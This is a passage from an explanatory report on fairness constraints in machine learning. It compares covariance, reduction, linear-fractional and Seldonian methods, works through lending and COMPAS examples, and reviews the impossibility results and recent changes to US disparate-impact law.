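This substitution makes training much easier. Each score is linear in the weights, and so is the covariance, so the limit on it becomes two linear inequalities. Standard methods such as logistic regression remain convex, and an ordinary solver can find the best weights for any given c. The model also does not need an applicant's sex as an input when it makes a decision.

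But groups with the same average score can have different selection rates. Suppose four women have scores of −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four men have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero and the model satisfies the constraint for any c. It approves 75% of the women and 25% of the men, a ratio of 0.33.

The covariance can also be nonzero when the selection rates are equal. If the women score 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the men score 9, 9, −1 and −1, the model approves half of each group, but the covariance is −1. Zafar and colleagues say that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough sample. This example contradicts that, because copying each applicant a thousand times would leave the covariance at −1. Dividing every weight by 10 would shrink the covariance to −0.1 without changing any decision.

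The proxy worked better on real records. Zafar and colleagues tested it on 45,222 people in the Adult data set, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and on 41,188 bank customers. In both data sets, lowering c raised the ratio of selection rates, and a covariance of zero corresponded to equal rates in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that they observed this relationship only empirically and that it depends on the classifier and the data. A bank that wants a ratio of 0.8 therefore has to try several values of c and check the selection rates for each.

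A newer approach gives up convexity to get closer to the real definition. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the approval threshold. In the example with scores of −3 and 3, the standard S-shaped logistic curve gives a gap of 12 percentage points and a curve five times as steep gives 49, compared with a true gap of 50. A steeper curve approximates the yes-or-no decision more closely but is harder to optimise, because it is nearly flat except close to the threshold. On the Adult data and a set of law school records, models trained with the smooth curves were about as accurate as those trained with the covariance limit.

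### Linear limits on averages

Agarwal and colleagues handle selection rates directly. Their method accepts any definition that the user can write as

M μ(h) ≤ c,

where h is the classifier, μ(h) is a list of averages, M is a table of fixed coefficients and c is a list of limits. Each average has the form E[H | C], as in the early Seldonian algorithms, but a single constraint may add or subtract several of them. The bank's limit on the selection gap becomes a − b ≤ 0.05 and b − a ≤ 0.05.

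Condition C must not depend on the model's decisions. "Women who would repay" is allowed because the bank can count these women in its records before training starts. Each approval then adds a fixed amount to the group's average, so the algorithm can treat a fairness limit as a penalty or bonus attached to each record. Predictive parity uses approval as the condition, so the size of the group changes whenever the model does. Agarwal and colleagues exclude it for this reason, along with calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each group.

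The algorithm turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the current model approves too many men. The algorithm might add a penalty of 0.2 for approving a man and a bonus of 0.2 for approving a woman. This is equivalent to weighting women who repaid and men who did not by 1.2, and men who repaid and women who did not by 0.8. Any training method that accepts weighted records can then produce a new classifier. The algorithm measures the gap again, adjusts the penalty and bonus, and repeats.

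The algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. This avoids the earlier problem that no penalty weight could select Model B. Suppose the bank uses Model A (90% accuracy, 15-point gap) for a third of applicants and Model C (84% accuracy, no gap) for the rest. The combined gap is 5 points and the accuracy is 86%, a point higher than Model B's. However, two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a grid search that returns a single fixed classifier, but it becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

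The method has a weaker guarantee than a Seldonian algorithm. With high probability, the true violation exceeds the limit by at most an amount that usually shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the relevant group. To allow for sampling error, the algorithm loosens the limit on the training data, so that it does not rule out a truly fair model by bad luck. A Seldonian safety test instead requires a margin below the limit.

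### The 80% rule and treatment equality

Giguere writes that the methods of Zafar and Agarwal are not general enough to support disparate impact, his name for the 80% rule, or treatment equality. For Zafar's method this is fair, since it enforces only a proxy. For Agarwal's method it is wrong about the 80% rule. If both selection rates are positive, multiplying out the ratios gives

a ≥ 0.8b and b ≥ 0.8a.

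Both are linear inequalities between conditional averages, and the conditions do not depend on the model. With more than two groups, the user writes one inequality for each ordered pair of groups. If the model approves nobody, the original ratio is undefined but the inequalities hold, so a user may also want to require a minimum selection rate.

The same step lets a Seldonian algorithm test the rule with a single average. For each pair used for the selection gap, the algorithm can multiply the man's decision by 0.8 and subtract the woman's. If the average of these values is at most zero, then a ≥ 0.8b. A second test with the roles reversed checks the other inequality.

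This test needs more data when selection rates are low. If the model approves exactly half of each group, the test needs about 600 pairs to confirm both inequalities using Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05. If the model approves 5% of each group, the test needs about 60,000 pairs, because 80% of 5% is 4%, which is only one percentage point lower.

Treatment equality does not simplify in this way. Multiplying out the ratios gives

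FN(women) × FP(men) = FN(men) × FP(women),

where FN counts wrongful refusals and FP counts wrongful approvals. All four numbers depend on the model, so both sides are products of unknowns. Agarwal and colleagues list treatment equality among the definitions their method can express, but they omit the details, and a simple example shows that it does not fit.

| Model | Women: FN, FP | Women: ratio | Men: FN, FP | Men: ratio |
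|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100, 100 | 1 | 10, 10 | 1 |
| Second | 20, 10 | 2 | 200, 100 | 2 |
| Random choice between them | 60, 55 | 1.09 | 105, 55 | 1.91 |

Two models can each satisfy treatment equality even though choosing between them by a coin toss violates it. But if two models both meet a set of linear limits on averages, choosing between them at random also meets those limits. No such set of limits can therefore express treatment equality, so Giguere is right about this definition.

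### Ratios that depend on the model

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, extended the range of definitions to ratios in which both the top and the bottom depend on the model. They call a group's statistic q linear-fractional if

q = (α₀ + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …) / (β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …),

where each r and s is an approval rate within a group that the model does not affect, and the coefficients α and β are fixed. The repayment rate among approved women has this form. It is the share of women who are creditworthy, times their approval rate, divided by the selection rate for all women, or 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.89.

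A fixed limit on such a ratio is linear. Suppose the bank wants at least 90% of approved women to repay. Then the number of approved women who repay must be at least 0.9 times the number approved. Each approved woman who repays adds 0.1 to the margin between these two quantities, and each who does not subtracts 0.9. The model above has a margin of 400 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.9 = −5, so it fails the requirement.

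Predictive parity requires only that women and men have similar rates, and sets no fixed limit such as 90%. Celis and colleagues therefore try many fixed ranges. To keep the smaller rate at or above 0.8 times the larger, with an error of at most 0.01, their algorithm solves 80 separate problems and returns the most accurate classifier it finds. One of these problems requires both groups' rates to lie between 0.72 and 0.9125. Enforcing two definitions at once would require roughly 10,000 problems at the same precision, because the number multiplies with each added definition.

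Treatment equality also fits this family if the user rewrites it. The ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals is equal for two groups exactly when wrongful refusals make up the same share of each group's errors. In the loan example, the shares are 100/150, or 67%, for women and 150/200, or 75%, for men. The share is linear-fractional because the number of wrongful refusals and the total number of errors are both linear. The user then has to state the tolerance in terms of shares.

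The next table sorts the six definitions by the methods that accept them. Zafar and colleagues extended the covariance method to error rates in a second paper.

| Definition | Covariance proxy | Linear limits on averages | Linear-fractional limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approximately | Yes | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Approximately | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Approximately | Yes | Yes |
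| 80% rule | Approximately | Yes, after multiplying out | Yes |
| Predictive parity | No | No | Yes |
| Treatment equality | No | No | Yes, as a share of errors |

Celis and colleagues gain this extra generality by assuming that the algorithm knows the joint distribution of features, sex and repayment. In practice it estimates the distribution from data, and any error weakens the guarantees on both accuracy and fairness. Their experiments used a simple estimate that treats features as independent and normally distributed within each class. On German credit records, the classifier brought the ratio of the two groups' false discovery rates to about 0.99. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, it reached only about 0.80, while an older method reached 0.98. The researchers attribute the COMPAS result to the poor fit of their estimate.

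On the Adult dataset, constraining selection rates raised the ratio between groups' rates from 0.33 to 0.89 and lowered accuracy from 83% to 77%. Constraining both selection rates and false discovery rates lowered accuracy to 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What current software accepts

Fairlearn, the library that *Tutorial D* called rigid, began as the code for Agarwal's method. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide says users can set the allowed violation as a difference or a ratio, so they can express a version of the 80% rule. According to Fairlearn, its reduction algorithms support only constraints that compare groups, so users cannot require similar treatment for similar individuals.

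However, Fairlearn compares each group's selection rate with the average for all applicants, not with the other groups' rates, so a user who enters 0.8 will not get the 80% rule. With two groups of equal size, a ratio of 0.8 allows one group's selection rate to be as low as 67% of the other's. The user would have to enter about 0.89 to enforce the 80% rule. Similarly, a difference limit of 5 points allows a gap of 10 points between the two groups.

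Predictive parity and related constraints remain hard to find in standard tools. *RISED* (2026) compares a new evaluation framework with Fairlearn 0.13, and lists demographic parity and equalized odds among Fairlearn's features but not calibration within subgroups. AI Fairness 360, another open-source toolkit, includes its own version of Agarwal's method. The example notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb* lists five constraints for it: demographic parity, equalized odds, and parity of true positive, false positive and overall error rates.

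AI Fairness 360 also includes the method of Celis and colleagues, which could in theory handle any linear-fractional statistic. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of bias mitigation tools, reports that the toolkit implements only two. This limit comes from the software rather than the mathematics, so a bank that wanted a third statistic would need a good programmer to add it.

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted method for training neural networks under constraints. They built a benchmark from US census data and used it to compare three recent algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

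### Whether the limits hold for new applicants

All three families enforce their limits on the training data or on a distribution estimated from it. Suppose a model approves about half of the 500 women and half of the 500 men in the bank's records, with a gap of exactly 5 points. Even if the bank had chosen the model without looking at these records, sampling error would leave the true gap anywhere from about −1 to 11 points. Training on the same records makes the measured gap even less reliable, because the algorithm can find a model that looks fair on them by chance.

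*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measured this effect in neural networks trained with several fairness methods on data sets including COMPAS and Adult. It compared unfairness on the training records with unfairness on new ones. Every method was less fair on new data, especially when there were few training records. The gap also varied between methods, so a user cannot correct for it with one standard margin.

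One response is to calculate how large the difference could be. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives upper bounds on error and unfairness for classifiers that combine many simpler ones by vote. Its experiments cover demographic parity, equalized odds and one other measure. For equalized odds, the calculation uses the observed share of each outcome in place of the true share, so it ignores sampling error in the observed shares.

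Adjusting a finished model can also increase the gap between groups that it is meant to reduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate approval threshold for each group, in eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice and healthcare. The tool reduced the selection gap in 9 of 14 combinations of model and domain where the gap started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the gap started below 5 points.

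Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and two of the eight evaluations overlapped. But all five failures among the large gaps reversed when the researchers either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data, which suggests that small samples and reused records caused the failures more than the definition of fairness did.

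## Algorithms that let the user write the definition

The fairness algorithms above restrict the definition mainly because their training methods can handle only certain kinds of constraint. A safety test avoids this difficulty because it checks a single finished model, so it needs only an upper bound on g for that model, however the algorithm found the model. In his dissertation, Giguere used this to build an interface that lets the user type g as a formula.

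Such an interface is useful partly because there are so many definitions to choose from. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Philip Thomas, the lead author of the 2019 paper, said that a recent paper had listed 21 definitions of fairness.

The interface accepts any definition that the user can write as

g(θ) = f(φ₁(θ), …, φₖ(θ)),

where each φ is a conditional average of the form E[H | C], and f combines these averages. The user can build f from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute values, maxima and minima. The earlier Seldonian form, E[H | C] − τ, is the special case with one average and f(v) = v − τ. The condition C may depend on the model's decisions, so the interface accepts predictive parity, which Agarwal and colleagues had to exclude. It also accepts treatment equality without any rewriting.

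### From a typed formula to an upper bound

Suppose the bank wants to enforce the 80% rule. With a and b again standing for the selection rates of women and men, the formula is

g(θ) = 0.8 − min(a/b, b/a).

The program first turns the typed text into a tree. The subtraction is at the top, with 0.8 on one branch and the minimum on the other. The minimum has two divisions below it, and the averages a and b are below those. The program uses a second set of rules to read the text of each average, such as the share of approvals among women, and check that it uses only known variables. It reports an error if the user mistypes the formula or names an unknown variable.

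The algorithm then calculates a confidence interval for each average, which is a lower and an upper limit that should contain the true value. It selects the held-out records that meet C and works out H for each one. The user has accepted a total failure probability of δ, so each of the k intervals may fail with probability δ/k. The chance that at least one fails is then at most k × δ/k = δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, and values of H between 0 and 1, each interval is

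observed average ± √(ln(2k/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of records that meet the condition. The 80% rule uses two averages, so with δ = 0.05 the logarithm is ln(80), or about 4.38. For 1,000 people per group the margin is 0.047.

Interval arithmetic combines these limits by taking the worst case at each step up the tree. To add two quantities, the algorithm adds their lower limits together and their upper limits together. To find the lowest possible ratio of two positive quantities, it divides the lower limit of the first by the upper limit of the second. The table shows the results when the model approves 45% of women and 50% of men in the held-out data.

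| Quantity | Observed | Interval with 1,000 per group | Interval with 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's selection rate, a | 0.45 | 0.403 to 0.497 | 0.429 to 0.471 |
| Men's selection rate, b | 0.50 | 0.453 to 0.547 | 0.479 to 0.521 |
| a/b | 0.90 | 0.737 to 1.096 | 0.824 to 0.983 |
| b/a | 1.11 | 0.912 to 1.356 | 1.017 to 1.214 |
| Smaller ratio | 0.90 | 0.737 to 1.096 | 0.824 to 0.983 |
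| g | −0.10 | −0.296 to 0.063 | −0.183 to −0.024 |

The safety test uses only the upper limit on g. With 1,000 people per group, that limit is 0.063, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. With 5,000, it is −0.024, and the algorithm releases the model. At these selection rates, a model needs about 2,840 people per group to pass.

The pairing method described earlier would need about 2,390 pairs for the same decision. It calculates only the two upper limits that the rule requires, while the interface calculates a lower and an upper limit for each average and so divides δ four ways. Giguere says that pairing severely reduces data efficiency, which is true when the groups differ in size, because pairing discards the surplus members of the larger group. With 500 women and 5,000 men, the margin for testing a ≥ 0.8b is 0.109 with pairing and 0.083 with the interface.

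### Testing the bounds on COMPAS records

To check whether the bounds hold as often as they should, Giguere needed to know the true value of g, so he treated 5,278 people from the COMPAS records as the entire population. He trained one model on all of them to predict who would reoffend, and calculated its true g under five definitions that compared white and non-white people: demographic parity, the 80% rule, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates.

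For each definition, he drew 1,000 random data sets of 1,000 people from this population and calculated an upper bound from each with δ = 0.05. The bound was above the true value in at least 95% of the data sets for all five definitions, with both Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test. The t-test's bounds were always tighter.

The experiment tested whether the bounds were valid but not whether the algorithm would release useful models, so a program that always gave 1,000 as its upper bound would also have passed. With 1,000 people, the Hoeffding version could not have released any model under four of the five definitions. Two groups of 500 give each selection rate a margin of 0.066, so the upper bound on the gap is at least 0.13 even when the observed rates are identical. That exceeds Giguere's tolerance of 0.10. Equal opportunity and predictive equality use only some of the records, so their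 margins are wider. For equalized odds, he added two gaps together, which requires four averages, and the upper bound on the total is at least 0.40.

### The student-grade experiments

Thomas and colleagues had already tested user-chosen definitions on the Brazilian student records. The table gives the results of the regression experiment described earlier, in which the limit was 0.05 on a four-point grade scale. A negative number means the model underestimated women relative to men.

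| Method | Women's average error minus men's |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 1.0 | 0.01 |

The quasi-Seldonian models had slightly larger squared errors than the standard ones. The soft constraint also met the limit on average when λ was 1.0, but it removed almost none of the difference when λ was 0.1. With the safety test, both values of λ gave acceptable results.

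This experiment provides little evidence about the failure probability. The researchers ran each algorithm once for each of the 43,303 students, training on all the others. The training sets were therefore almost identical, whereas δ refers to the probability of failure across freshly drawn training sets.

A second experiment used fresh samples and an early version of the typed interface. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. The researchers enforced the same five definitions that Giguere later used for COMPAS, comparing women and men. They required a ratio of at least 0.8 for the 80% rule. The largest allowed gap was 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.20 for both equal opportunity and predictive equality, and the two gaps in equalized odds could total at most 0.35. For each training set size, they ran 250 trials and measured fairness on a larger,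 separate set of students.

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the chosen limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and every sample size. Standard classifiers usually broke it. Fairlearn (using the method of Agarwal and colleagues) and Fairness Constraints (the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues) each produced unfair models under at least one definition. With small samples, both often failed even on definitions they were built for.

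But the comparison disadvantaged Fairlearn more than these results suggest. The available code could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so for the other three definitions the researchers used it to enforce equalized odds and then evaluated the results against the definition being tested. One of the three tolerance settings for those definitions was 1.0, which imposes no limit because two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

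The Seldonian algorithms could also decline to return a model, which counted as safe, while the others always returned one. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes had low accuracy and often returned no model when data were scarce. With enough data, it consistently returned fair models about as accurate as the best alternatives. They also suggest that Fairlearn could be part of a better Seldonian algorithm. A safety test can check a model from any source, so the experiment partly measured the benefit of having such a test at all.

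Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the comparison with a newer version of Fairlearn and 50 trials per sample size. Fairlearn now came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it still broke the limits, including the 80% rule, which it broke with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data and never broke a limit. Fifty trials without a failure are too few to confirm a 5% limit, since a true failure rate of almost 6% could produce the same result. The tutorial allows a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and attributes this figure to the original experiment, but that experiment used 0.15.

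The framework's developers ran both comparisons. The closest thing to an outside test is in *Example*, where Lacy used the group's software to build a model that predicts the recurrence of breast cancer. The model was meant to be fair to patients regardless of menopausal status. It won a student competition for users of the software, and one of the software's developers edited the published version, so it was not an independent check on the guarantees.

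### Formulas that are hard to bound

A user may be able to type a definition that the algorithm can almost never certify. Interval arithmetic treats each average as if it could vary independently within its interval. Giguere gives the example of adding the average of some quantity to the average of its negative. The sum is always zero, but if the first interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5 and the second from −0.5 to −0.4, the interval for the sum runs from −0.1 to 0.1. This bound is valid but looser than necessary, so the algorithm refuses more often.

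The same problem makes the result depend on how the user types the formula. Let x be the share of applicants the bank wrongly refuses and y the share it wrongly approves, and suppose both intervals run from 0.1 to 0.2. Wrongful refusals as a share of all errors can be typed as x/(x + y) or as 1/(1 + y/x), which are equal for all positive x and y. The first gives an interval from 0.25 to 1, because the arithmetic lets x be 0.2 in the numerator and 0.1 in the denominator. The second uses x only once, so its interval is narrower, from 0.33 to 0.67. A bank unaware of this could receive No Solution Found merely because it typed the first version.

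Ratios cause trouble when the denominator is small. If the denominator's confidence interval includes zero, the ratio has no upper or lower limit and the algorithm must refuse to return a model. Treatment equality, for example, compares two groups' ratios of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals. The earlier loan model wrongly approved 50 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men, a rate of 5% in each group. Because the definition uses four averages, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 people is just over 5 percentage points, so the interval for each 5% rate includes zero. With 10,000 people per group and the same rates, the ratios would still be 2 and 3, a difference of 1, but the upper limit on that difference would be about 3.6.

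The interface also does not accept an average inside another average. Giguere's example is variance, which measures how far values spread around their mean:

E[(H − E[H])²].

In this case the user can get around the restriction by typing E[H²] − E[H] × E[H], which equals the variance and contains only separate averages. The average absolute distance from the mean cannot, in general, be rewritten this way. Giguere suggests extending the interface to nested averages and adding special intervals for quantities such as the average of the worst outcomes, which the current interface would bound loosely.

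### Harms that the records do not show

Every average needs a value of H that the program can calculate from a record and the model's output. Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to describe in this way. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, mentions a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. Few users could write a formula that forbids this, although anyone who saw it would know it must not happen again.

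Other harms are simple to define but cannot be measured from the data. The bank can write a formula for the share of creditworthy women whom its model refuses. To calculate that share, it has to know which women would have repaid, but it has seen repayments only from people who received loans. If its old scoring rule rejected many creditworthy women, its records do not show that they were creditworthy.

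The program also cannot check whether the user typed the intended definition. Giguere describes equal opportunity as equal false negative rates, but in the COMPAS experiment his formula for it compares false positive rates, and his formula for predictive equality compares false negative rates. The swap does not affect his results, because he tested both formulas. A bank that made the same mistake would get a valid guarantee for a definition it had not meant to use.

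### When the user needs an answer

Anything that loosens the bounds makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found. In the simulated hiring problem described earlier, Thomas and colleagues' Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the user can't tell from this result whether more data would help or whether no model could meet the requirement.

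Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable for users who must make a decision but have no existing rule to fall back on when the algorithm refuses to return one. A new lender, for example, has to answer its applicants, and rejecting them all is also a decision.

Giguere sees a case for a purpose-built algorithm here. A general-purpose algorithm lets the user write almost any definition of unsafe behaviour, so it has to allow for requirements that no model can satisfy. It also sets aside some of its training data for the safety test.

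A designer who knows the definition in advance can often guarantee that a safe answer exists. If the bank cares only about equal selection rates, the algorithm can fall back on approving half of all applicants at random. Random approval has no selection gap in any population, so the algorithm never has to return No Solution Found. This fallback would be a poor lending policy, and would stop working if the bank added a second requirement, such as a minimum repayment rate among approved applicants. Conformal risk control has a similar fallback, its most cautious setting, which is safe by assumption.

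Thomas and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee for users with little data. The algorithm would return a model unless one could show from the available data, with high confidence, that it was unfair. This would produce an answer for any sample size, but it reverses the burden of proof, so almost any model would pass with a small sample. They prefer the t-test version as a compromise between this and the strict guarantee.

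### The Seldonian Toolkit

The Seldonian Toolkit is free software that implements the typed interface. Several of the researchers behind the 2019 paper developed it with Hoag and Kostas. It has two Python libraries and a graphical interface. The Engine library trains a model and runs the safety test. The Experiments library compares the result with other methods. It plots each method's accuracy, how often it returns a model and how often it breaks the limit, all against the amount of data. In the graphical interface, the user builds a formula by dragging blocks such as "positive rate", "men" and "absolute value" into place, or starts from one of five ready-made fairness definitions.

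A user who prefers to type can enter the 80% rule like this, where PR stands for positive rate:

`min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]),(PR | [F])/(PR | [M])) >= 0.8`

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* shows a complete run on 1,000 simulated data points. The user asks for a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The lower limit is artificial, chosen to conflict with the goal of minimizing the error. The Engine trains on 400 points, runs the safety test on the rest and returns a model with an error of about 1.61. The margins in the test are about 0.12, so a model with an error of around 1.4 would probably pass too. The guarantee covers the limits the user sets, not how close the model comes to the best one available.

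Hoag and colleagues show how much data this approach can need, using simulated house prices in two zip codes. The model had to be similarly accurate in both. Ordinary linear regression always violated this requirement, while the Seldonian model never did but was less accurate overall. The Engine returned no models until it had about 1,000 data points.

The software is more limited than the theory. According to Seldonian ML, it supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so a user who needs a guarantee without approximate assumptions cannot get one from it. It works with neural networks and linear models but cannot train random forests or support vector machines. In September 2026, the project's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, still listed training and testing models without programming as a future feature. Development of at least the Experiments library seems to have slowed.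 In December 2024, the *seldonian-experiments* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, dated the library's latest version to January 2024.

The toolkit's documented uses are all in research and teaching. Hoag and colleagues reported that six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts were applying it to different problems and sending feedback. The toolkit's home page lists follow-up papers and possible applications, including loans, criminal sentencing and insulin dosing, but no bank, court or hospital that uses the software.

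## Definitions that conflict, change or depend on later outcomes

A bank that can use any formula for fairness still has to choose one, and some formulas that each sound fair cannot be satisfied at the same time. Researchers proved this conflict while studying a dispute about criminal defendants.

### Why equal error rates and predictive parity conflict

COMPAS, the source of the criminal records in several experiments above, is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction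 with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings and showed that they were connected.

Her argument uses four quantities, which she calculates separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Predictive parity requires this to be equal across groups.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
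- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

Any three of these determine the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. Counting people gives false positive rates of 30% in the first group and about 13% in the second, which matches the formula for the false positive rate.

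| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk (30% of those labelled) | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

No training method can close this gap without changing PPV or FNR. The designer could lower the first group's FPR to 12.9% and keep its PPV at 0.7, but its FNR would then rise to 70%.

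In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The formula also applies to the earlier loan classifier, where p is the share of applicants who would repay. The classifier's false positive rates were 10% for women and 20% for men. If the bank lowered the men's PPV from 92% to match the women's 89% and changed nothing else, the men's false positive rate would rise to 30%.

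### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. The first, calibration, requires that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not reoffend.

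Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of reoffenders. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If x and y are the same in both groups, the two groups in the table give

500x + 500y = 500 and 700x + 300y = 300.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool predicts every case perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can all hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

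They also proved that if all three conditions hold to within a small error, the population must be close to one of the two exceptions, and closer still if the permitted error is smaller. By Chouldechova's formula, base rates of 50% and 30%, with a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, give false positive rates of 5% and 2.1%, and a 5-point tolerance would cover the difference. With the less accurate tool in the table, the gap between the false positive rates is 17 points. Letting PPV and FNR each differ by 5 points between the groups, around the same midpoints, only reduces that gap to about 11 points.

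If a bank gives a Seldonian algorithm conflicting requirements, the algorithm will therefore almost always return "No Solution Found", however much data the bank collects. The bank can often spot the conflict beforehand by putting its base rates into the formula.

The mathematics does not determine which requirement to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for some hiring and admissions decisions but hard to justify for predicting crime. She also shows that the harm depends on how people use the prediction. If a court added 24 months to the sentence of anyone labelled high risk, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve an average of 4 months more than such people in the second. If the label led to extra support instead, a false positive would give someone help they did not need, and a false negative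 would leave out someone who needed it. A designer who builds in one definition cannot know which way the tool will be used.

### The 80% rule in employment law

The 80% rule has a legal source, but that does not settle the choice for the bank in the earlier examples, because the rule was written for employment decisions. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the official text from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

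The rule also leaves more room for judgement than the formula the bank typed earlier. Suppose one employer hires 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would remove the difference. Another employer hires 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men. The ratio is 0.9, but a difference that large among so many people is very unlikely to be due to chance. The formula flags the first employer and clears the second. The guidelines let agencies consider statistical and practical significance, so an agency could reach the opposite conclusion in both cases.

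Adverse impact also does not always make a selection procedure unlawful. An employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job, and an algorithm cannot calculate whether it is job-related from selection rates.

The guidelines also say that an employer choosing between procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact. Checking this requires comparing a model with its alternatives, so a function g that scores each model on its own cannot express it. In the earlier loan example, Model B met the bank's 5-point limit, while Model C had no gap and was one point less accurate. An employer facing the same choice might have to use Model C if the two counted as equally valid.

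According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the EEOC warned in 2023 that passing the 80% rule might not be enough to show that hiring software was lawful. The agency added that an employer could be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development.

### Changes to US law since April 2025

The 80% rule helps enforce disparate-impact liability, which holds an organisation responsible for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. In 1971 the Supreme Court recognised this liability in employment, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

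On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Attorney General to start repealing related regulations and consider whether federal law overrides state versions of this liability. According to the order, the liability pushes businesses to consider race in their decisions.

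The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 that removed disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. If two banks use models that make identical decisions, their selection gaps are the same, so a formula that measures the gap cannot show whether either bank meant to discriminate.

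The Small Business Administration removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules in September 2026, following several other agencies. The agency still allows unequal outcomes to be used as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*.

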